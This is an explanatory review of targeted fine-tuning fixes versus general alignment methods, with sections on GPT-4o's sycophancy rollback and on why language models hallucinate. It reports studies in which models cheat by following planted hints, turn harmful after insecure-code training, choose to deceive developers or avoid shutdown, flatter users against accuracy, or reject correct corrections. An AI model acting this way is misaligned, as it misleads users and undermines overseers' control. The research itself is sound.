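# Case-by-case fine-tuning fixes versus general alignment methods for language models

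## What counts as a targeted fix, and what counts as a general method

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that have been given further training. They have recurring faults, such as flattering users, stating falsehoods as fact, slanting answers on political questions and repeating stereotypes. A developer who finds such a fault can train the model against it in the situations where it turned up, or try to change something more basic that should improve the model's behaviour even in situations nobody thought to test. The two approaches differ in cost and in how they fail, and one test score is not enough to tell whether either has worked.

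### How an assistant is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or part of one). The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions.

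Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Preference training comes next. People, or a second model called a reward model, judge which of several responses is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons. Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as arithmetic.

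*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for one such pipeline, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate saved versions (checkpoints) as well as the finished models. The larger model's pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens. A midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens then improved its mathematics, code and question answering, and another short stage trained it to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, compared with about nine days for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together. But the team also included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare for post-training, so a "base" model may already have some of an assistant's habits.

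A developer can intervene at any of these stages. The last, and the one that requires the fewest resources, is the system prompt, a text the developer places before the conversation and users usually don't see. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when someone removes it. Other interventions span several stages. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how the company uses a single written account of how its Claude models should behave, and why, to produce training documents, sample conversations and rankings of responses.

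### Two ends of a scale

A targeted fix is training data, a reward or an instruction aimed at one observed fault in the situations where it appeared. Suppose a developer discovers that its model agrees with users' medical mistakes. For example, a user writes that antibiotics will cure the flu and asks how many to take, and the model agrees and suggests a dose. The developer makes a targeted fix by collecting a thousand conversations in which users make medical mistakes, writing a polite correction for each, and fine-tuning the model on them.

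A second developer with the same problem trains on conversations in which users are wrong about tax law or a bug in their code, or want praise for a weak poem. The replies explain why agreement would not help. The developer also adds articles about an assistant that puts accuracy ahead of approval. Hardly any of this material mentions medicine. This training is a general method, meaning that it is intended to change behaviour in situations that its data do not resemble.

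Most real corrections fall between a targeted fix and a general method, and training on one narrow subject can change a model's behavior on others. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under its brand name. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied every time, although earlier tests showed they could match the drug names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall the facts first, both correctly rejected 94% of the requests. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 such requests paired with clear refusals. On cancer drugs absent from the training data, GPT-4o-mini rejected 12% of the false requests before fine-tuning and all of them afterward, giving the right reason for 79%. Results were similar for requests about singers, writers and places.

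Fine-tuning on 300 examples about drugs changed the models' answers about geography. But every test request had the same form, treating two names for one thing as names for two different things. The antibiotics user makes a different kind of mistake, and these results don't show whether the tuned models would correct it.

### Four questions to ask of any correction

A correction's reach is how far it holds beyond its training examples. To measure it, a developer needs a held-out test whose situations differ from those used in training. For the medical model, the test could include users who misstate tax law, or users who make a medical error halfway through a request to edit a letter. If the model corrects these users too, the fix works beyond the kinds of cases it was trained on.

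Durability is whether the correction survives further training, which nearly every model receives. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this on a model organism, a model trained to have a known fault so that researchers can try remedies on it. Theirs, built from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. SFT on hinted questions with honest solutions cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. Training the repaired model further on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the rate to 11.1%, and training it instead on 2,000 examples of the original cheating raised it to 35.5%.

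A fix can also have side effects, meaning changes in other behaviour or in ability. The obvious check on the medical model is to give it users who are right and count how often it contradicts them. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check, and their two tuned models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests. They considered this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals and scored nearly as well as before on general benchmarks. Twenty requests is a small sample, but a model that refused eight out of twenty valid requests would annoy most users.

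Reducing one fault can also worsen others that the fix did not target. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce one kind of stereotype at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) in ten models, and scored all four kinds after each attempt. The score combined balance with the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. It improved significantly for the targeted kind in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on the other kinds. The practice of scoring neighbouring faults carries over to SFT, but the percentages do not, because the study used prompts, small edits to the weights and changes to the network's internal signals.

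The remaining question is how much work the next fix takes. If the medical model turns out to flatter users about legal matters as well, the developer may need another thousand conversations and another round of tests, or may need much less because of the earlier training. The developer can find out by repairing the second fault in two copies of the model, one with the earlier correction and one without, and comparing the data and labour each needs. Chen and colleagues point out that their factual hints scale badly, because someone has to know in advance which fact each false request will depend on.

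A better score on the test that the developer trained on doesn't settle whether a fix is targeted or general. The medical model could earn a perfect score by contradicting anyone who mentions a drug. In a real example, He et al. took a cheating version of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and applied gradient ascent, which is in effect training in reverse on the bad examples. The cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. But the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly, so it had stopped following the hints without going back to solving the problems.

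Training a model on a test also makes the test unreliable. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on scenarios like those in one of Anthropic's evaluations lowered the misbehaviour score on that evaluation but did not change misbehaviour on separate audits. The fault remains, and the developer can no longer use that evaluation to detect it.

### Where a fault can come from

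A fault can come from the architecture (how the network computes), the training objective (what training rewards, such as predicting the next token), the pretraining text or post-training. The source affects which fix to choose. If the medical model flatters because raters preferred agreeable answers, the developer can change the ratings. If it learned deference from web text, medical corrections may hide the tendency without removing it, so that it reappears on other topics.

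Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the easiest way to get evidence of where a fault came from, but it easily misleads, because it shows when the fault became visible, which may be well after the model acquired it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, one measure of that bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50 when the model T5 was fine-tuned, and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 when another model, OLMo, was fine-tuned. Because these scores alone would suggest that the fine-tuning data caused the bias, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on the other's data, with several random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. The swap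 used a light form of fine-tuning that may understate what full fine-tuning can do, but fully fine-tuned versions of two other models showed the same pattern.

Comparing checkpoints from one model's training helps identify the stage that introduced a fault. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for three open base models. Olmo 3 is especially useful because it has several post-training branches from the same base, including one that uses reinforcement learning without SFT. If a fault appears in the other branches but not in that one, SFT or preference training is the likely cause.

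Researchers test the effect of pretraining text by changing the text and keeping the architecture the same. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research, reran parts of pretraining with the gendered words swapped and measured the change in gender bias. Rerunning the same model matters because two separately collected datasets differ in too many ways at once. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the text contained about AI. The test offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered that to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the text, lowered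 it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Part of the difference remained after both models went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect. It raised the rate only to 51%, had no effect on questions without matching documents, and left the model better behaved than the ordinary one after post-training. The training text is clearly a cause of this fault, but adding more bad text does not always make the model behave worse.

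The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. Models trained to predict the next token often learn that A is B and then fail when asked what B is, a failure known as the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared next-token training with two objectives that hide words and train the model to fill them in using the text on both sides. On reversed facts about invented celebrities, next-token training scored near zero and the two fill-in objectives scored 86.4% and 45.0%. The models also differed in architecture and pretraining, so a second experiment provides better evidence. It kept the fill-in objectives but never hid the name that came first in a fact, and accuracy dropped to zero. The successful models appeared to store a fact and its reverse separately. Even a change to the training objective can therefore work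 like a targeted fix, by supplying the missing answers one by one.

Changing the architecture while holding the data fixed is rarer still. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared five pairs of models trained on the same text. The Pythia models use attention, the mechanism by which most language models combine information from different parts of a text, and the Mamba models use an alternative. The largest model of each kind answered just 3 of 200 obscure factual questions, so removing attention made no visible difference to missing knowledge, though scores that low could hide a modest effect. When the researchers planted a false statement in the prompt, the Pythia model repeated it in 650 of 666 cases and the Mamba model in 566. Both errors belong to one broad category of false answers, but the architecture visibly affected only how often the models repeated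 planted statements.

An untrained network offers another test, since it has seen no data at all. Language models tend to use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this pattern from the structure of the network. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so early words reach the output by many more routes. In a simplified network of H layers, the influence of a word at relative position x (0 is the start of the text, 1 the end) is

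(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere. With more layers, it rises steeply towards the start and falls to almost zero in the middle. Direct connections that carry each word's signal past the layers keep it from vanishing at the final word. An untrained 24-layer network closely matched the full prediction, and the pattern remained after ordinary pretraining.

In the experiments of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models did not get "lost in the middle" when the training data had no positional bias. This is compatible with Chowdhury's result, which measures how strongly each word can influence the output, not retrieval accuracy. Chowdhury also doesn't claim that training cannot overcome the bias. The architecture creates a positional bias, and the training data seem to determine how much it leads to errors.

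### The case for each approach

Targeted fixes need few resources. Three hundred examples were enough for Chen and colleagues, whereas each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 processor-hours. Tice and colleagues did find, however, that adding their documents only in the final tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Targeted fixes are also easy to check, because the developer can say exactly what the model should do. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues make a related point in *Claude's Constitution*, that rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue around. A targeted fix may also be enough when the fault is narrow. When He and colleagues retrained their repaired Qwen3-4B on 2,000 cheating examples, plain supervised fine-tuning aimed at the hints held up better than the reinforcement-learning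 method they had designed for durability.

One argument for general methods is that nobody can list in advance every situation a model will meet. The medical developer can cover antibiotics and vaccines and still miss a user's mistake in a question about a pet. A model may also learn something from a narrow rule that the rule's author did not intend. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person, might generalize to being the kind of assistant that protects itself first. They present this as their current understanding and give no measurements to support it. They also concede that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate than rules, and Anthropic keeps fixed rules for a few behaviours with especially high stakes.

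The choice between a targeted fix and a general method therefore depends largely on how wide the fault is, and a developer seldom knows that when the first complaint arrives. He and colleagues also built a model that gave harmful answers to many kinds of open questions after training on insecure computer code. There was no trigger to target, so they had to use general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but it rose again to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, so the general examples did not guarantee a lasting repair either.

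Kutasov and colleagues accept direct training for some narrow faults. In the routine they describe, researchers first form a hypothesis about the cause and test it by experiment, then compare remedies on a held-out test before trying one in a large training run. For the medical model, that would mean checking whether it also gives way on tax law before writing any medical corrections.

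## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o rollback and where flattery comes from

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A well-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

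### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the company's written guidelines or liked by users. The April update changed several things, including how the model used feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

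Neither account gives the weights or describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, since people sometimes reward agreeable answers, but OpenAI presented its whole explanation as an early assessment.

Before release, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it relied on the results. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because, like the new reward, it treated immediate user approval as evidence of quality. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

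Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a targeted fix, while the rollback removed the entire update, including whatever had caused the sycophancy.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try an opt-in trial phase with users, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. Most of these measures make a sycophantic update easier to catch, while only the changes to feedback and training could make one less likely.

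### Do human preferences teach flattery?

OpenAI's explanation matches the usual view of where sycophancy comes from. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested which of 23 features predicted the answer people preferred in comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, other things being equal, so the data partly encouraged sycophancy and partly discouraged it.

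Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such data make a model worse. Take prompts in which the user believes something false, and let *p* be the probability that the base model agrees. Training with strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales. For small β the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

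β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

If the base model agrees 20% of the time, β is 0.4 and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting, the rate rises by about 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points. If agreeing earns less, the rate falls. When *p* is close to zero, the rate barely changes, because this kind of training amplifies answers the model already gives. On OpenAI's account, the main reward had kept the extra reward for agreeing negative or small, and the new signals increased it.

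It is less clear than it was in 2023 whether real preference data reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so they graded the user's claims as well as the answers. In the full version of the same Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

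Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. The troubling exception was Chatbot Arena, where the gap reached 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer on the same kind of claim. Open voting by users who want an answer for themselves is more like ChatGPT's thumbs buttons than like paid annotation, so the Arena figure somewhat supports OpenAI's explanation.

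Sycophancy can also rise after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. OpenAI had noticed that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Sycophancy at every stage of training

If preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should jump when preference training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three families of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three benchmarks:

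- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then argues for a wrong answer with increasing force. The score is the rate at which correct answers turn into incorrect ones.
- The Perez benchmark gives a user's background and opinions and asks the model to pick one of two positions. A score of 50% would mean no lean towards the user.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice, including posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. It measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

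The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. "Preference" is the checkpoint after preference training. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models had further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while the final SmolLM3 is a merge of two checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
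| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

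On the Perez benchmark, the OLMo 3 base model sided with the user 71.6% of the time. SFT added 8.0 points, and preference training added another 2.2. The SFT model's score was therefore 97% of the preference-trained model's (79.6/81.8). Yang and colleagues computed this ratio for all nine rows of their table, and it was at least 92% in each. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came from the final reinforcement learning, which does not involve rating conversations.

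The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in some rows because the SFT model's score includes sycophancy already present in the base model. Tülu 3 has the lowest ratio, on the Perez benchmark. Its score rose 19.9 points between the base and preference-trained models, and preference training supplied 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The evidence that SFT increases sycophancy is much stronger on ELEPHANT, where all three models' scores rose by at least 27 points during SFT and hardly changed afterwards. On SycEval, the base models scored highest, but they also produce many malformed answers, which the researchers had to filter out.

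Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for a cause. To find a direction associated with sycophancy, they averaged the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads text) over answers that agreed with a user and subtracted the average over answers that disagreed. Pushing SmolLM3's activations along this direction raised a sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100, and Tülu 3 responded similarly, but OLMo 3's score barely rose. The researchers then measured how far each training example pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

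This evidence is correlational. A dataset can activate the direction without having taught the model anything, and the highest-scoring datasets were full of cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone. Retraining a model without those datasets would be a better test. All three models are also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much of their SFT data came from larger commercial models that had themselves had preference training, so human preferences may have entered that way.

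### Why other studies blame preference training

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training with DPO.

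The training data contained no examples of a model giving in, and only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs had a user correcting a fact. The researchers traced most of the effect to how the developers had made about half of the pairs. In these, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. When users push back, the large model gives in 22.5 times as often. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, and the trained model seems to have picked up the large model's tendency to give in along with its better writing. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected labels were swapped. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not help, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

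This helps explain why OLMo 3 accounts for three of the four increases after preference training in Yang and colleagues' table. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool, and Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly at this stage. When they rewrote its preference pairs using the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. The way developers build the pairs evidently matters more than whether they use preference training. In both families, software chose the preferred answers without human votes, so Yang and colleagues' results can't rule out the thumbs-up button as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

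The type of test explains more of the disagreement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how much the user's claim shifted it, which a simple count of changed answers mixes up. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's 10%. Its lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio, is ln 8, or about 2.1. A claim that reduces the lead by 1.5 influences the model without changing its answer, while one that reduces it by 2.5 flips the answer. Because post-training makes models more confident in their answers, a model can flip less often even when it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

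With this measure, Yao and colleagues found that deference to a claim placed in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained one. SycEval's objections name a wrong answer and invent support for it, and half come before the question. This is probably why Yang and colleagues' base models scored so high. Blank and colleagues mostly used bare objections after the model had answered. Because the two behaviours have different origins, a remedy for one may not work on the other.

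### Whether honesty about facts extends to flattery

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to doubt that developers can avoid treating each form separately by training the model to be honest in general. Its main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to sort statements into true and false. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples without changing the model. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

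The researchers fitted probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. To build a set of sycophantic lies, they then asked Llama-3.3-70B a science or mathematics question, asked it again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer, and selected cases where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. They paired each case with one that had the same question and biography, but in which the model kept its original answer.

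They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they had been fitted to and transferred well among the other four, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

A probe fitted on facts learns whatever direction separates true from false in those examples, usually a mixture of a general signal and signals specific to the subject. It fails on the sycophancy examples because honest and dishonest answers there differ along another direction, so its output hardly changes between them. The alignment between two probes' directions, adjusted for how much the activations vary along each, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98). A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on every one, including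 sycophancy. So a shared signal exists, but examples from one subject aren't enough to find it.

Post-training widens the gap. Probes fitted on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59, and Qwen models showed a similar change.

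The result suggests that teaching a model to be accurate about facts could leave its sycophancy largely intact, but it isn't proof, because nobody in this study trained a model to be honest. A probe shows what researchers can extract from the network, which may differ from what the network uses to choose its words. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama along the general truth direction, its preference for correct answers on a factual test weakened slightly, while most of the subject-specific directions strengthened it slightly. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model for honesty and then measure its sycophancy on unrelated questions.

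It is also debatable whether these answers are lies. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave four recent commercial models false claims from a user. The models shifted towards the user's answer about as much when told that only a private grader would see the reply as when told that the user would. That looks more like a change of belief than an attempt to please the user, and if the model's belief has changed, a factual probe may find no internal sign that the answer is false. However, Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which suggests mere compliance.

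### Three ways to train against it

The oldest of the three remedies is a targeted fix. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) added user opinions to public language tasks and fine-tuned Google's PaLM models to answer without being swayed by them. This reduced sycophancy, but later tests on other models found that the fix carried over poorly to other forms of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used similar data to train LLaMA2-7B to resist errors in the user's question. The model's accuracy on such questions rose from 6.8% to 20.1%, but when users challenged an answer it had already given, its accuracy was 8.2%, down from 12.4% before this training.

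Consistency training removes the need to write correct answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first ask the model a plain question and record its reply. They then add a user's preference for a wrong answer and train the model to give the recorded reply anyway. A variant trains the model's activations to match instead of its words. Because the replies come from the current model, this avoids training it on an older model's weaker replies, which can lower accuracy. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 90.3% to 66.4%.

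Training on the model's own responses raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided sycophancy from 86.0% to 89.2%, while accuracy fell by about one point. Gemma 3 27B improved from 67.8% to 79.5%. The test questions came from a different source than the training questions, but both sets involved a user suggesting a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that the improvement carries across subjects, but it provides little evidence about other forms of flattery. The method also relies on the model answering well when nobody is influencing it, because consistency training teaches it to give the same answer under pressure, even if that answer is wrong.

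Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, trains the reasoning that comes before the answer. A search procedure tries many chains of reasoning, branching more where the model is uncertain. Each step gets a reward based on how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, and the finished chain gets another if its answer is right. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps with higher rewards more likely. SMART raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy under user challenge from 12.4% to 51.6%, close to the 55.6% it scored with no challenge.

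SMART generalized further than the other methods in the comparison, but it was far from general. Slightly rewording the challenge "I don't think that's right" brought LLaMA2-7B down to 38.9%. A model trained only on challenges scored 35.2% when the error was in the user's question. The method also needs questions with known answers, which most requests for personal advice don't have. Both teams tested their models right after the fix, so it is unknown whether the improvements last.

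### Models that stop listening

Beigi and colleagues also checked for over-correction, in which a model trained to resist mistaken users rejects correct ones too. They used 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. A simulated user then suggested the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, show how differently the methods behaved:

| Method | Correct despite an error in the user's question | Accepted a correct suggestion |
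|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic counter-examples | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 50.3 | 79.6 |

The model fine-tuned to resist users rejected more than half of the correct suggestions. The same training did worse on Mistral-7B, which accepted only 27.4% of them. The results don't include how often the unmodified models accepted a correction, so the closest baseline is the step-by-step prompt, which involves no training. Against that baseline, SMART didn't lower acceptance on Qwen2.5 and lowered it by about three points on LLaMA2. Irpan and colleagues didn't run a test like this, but they warn that consistency training could teach a model to ignore too much. The risk is clear because every user opinion in their training data was wrong.

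Current commercial models show the same trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only the user. In two open models, deleting a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

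Instructions are an unreliable remedy for sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that a plain instruction to avoid it made a Llama model agree with users more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree more. Asking the models to reason through a counterfactual version of the question worked better.

The most direct remedy for over-correction is to reward a model for responding to evidence as well as for resisting pressure. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), Mohsin trained five models with separate rewards for holding a position under social pressure and for responding to the evidence in the prompt. The training examples varied the authority of the person applying pressure and included evidence for opposing conclusions. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a benchmark where users hint at an answer, a form of pressure absent from the training. For the medical model that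 agreed with a user about antibiotics and flu, the equivalent would be to pair each training example of a mistaken user with one in which the user corrects the model and has a good source.

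## False answers: a limit of the architecture or a result of training

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Most of the evidence suggests that language models give false answers because of what pretraining and post-training reward, although some false answers do depend on how the network works. Another common explanation is that the architecture is at fault, because a network that only predicts the next word does not represent whether a statement is true and so will always make things up. If so, later training could hide the problem but never remove it.

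### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples and apply them to new sums. But no rule gives the publication year of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). A model has to learn the year from text that states it, preferably more than once.

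The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model, roughly speaking, produces each kind of statement as often as it occurs in real text. Suppose half of all new posts about what somebody had for lunch describe lunches that the training text never mentioned. A calibrated model then gives about half of its probability to lunches absent from its training text. It can't distinguish the real ones from the imaginary ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that half goes to invented lunches.

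To estimate how many future facts will be new, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: count the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their simplest result holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here *n* is the number of training documents. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that the last two terms are negligible with realistic amounts of data. The rate therefore depends mainly on miscalibration and on facts that appear only once in the training data.

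This doesn't account for every hallucination. Most books and articles appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references to them. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, and that a different architecture or learning algorithm might help. By June 2026, a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

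### Why generating is harder than checking

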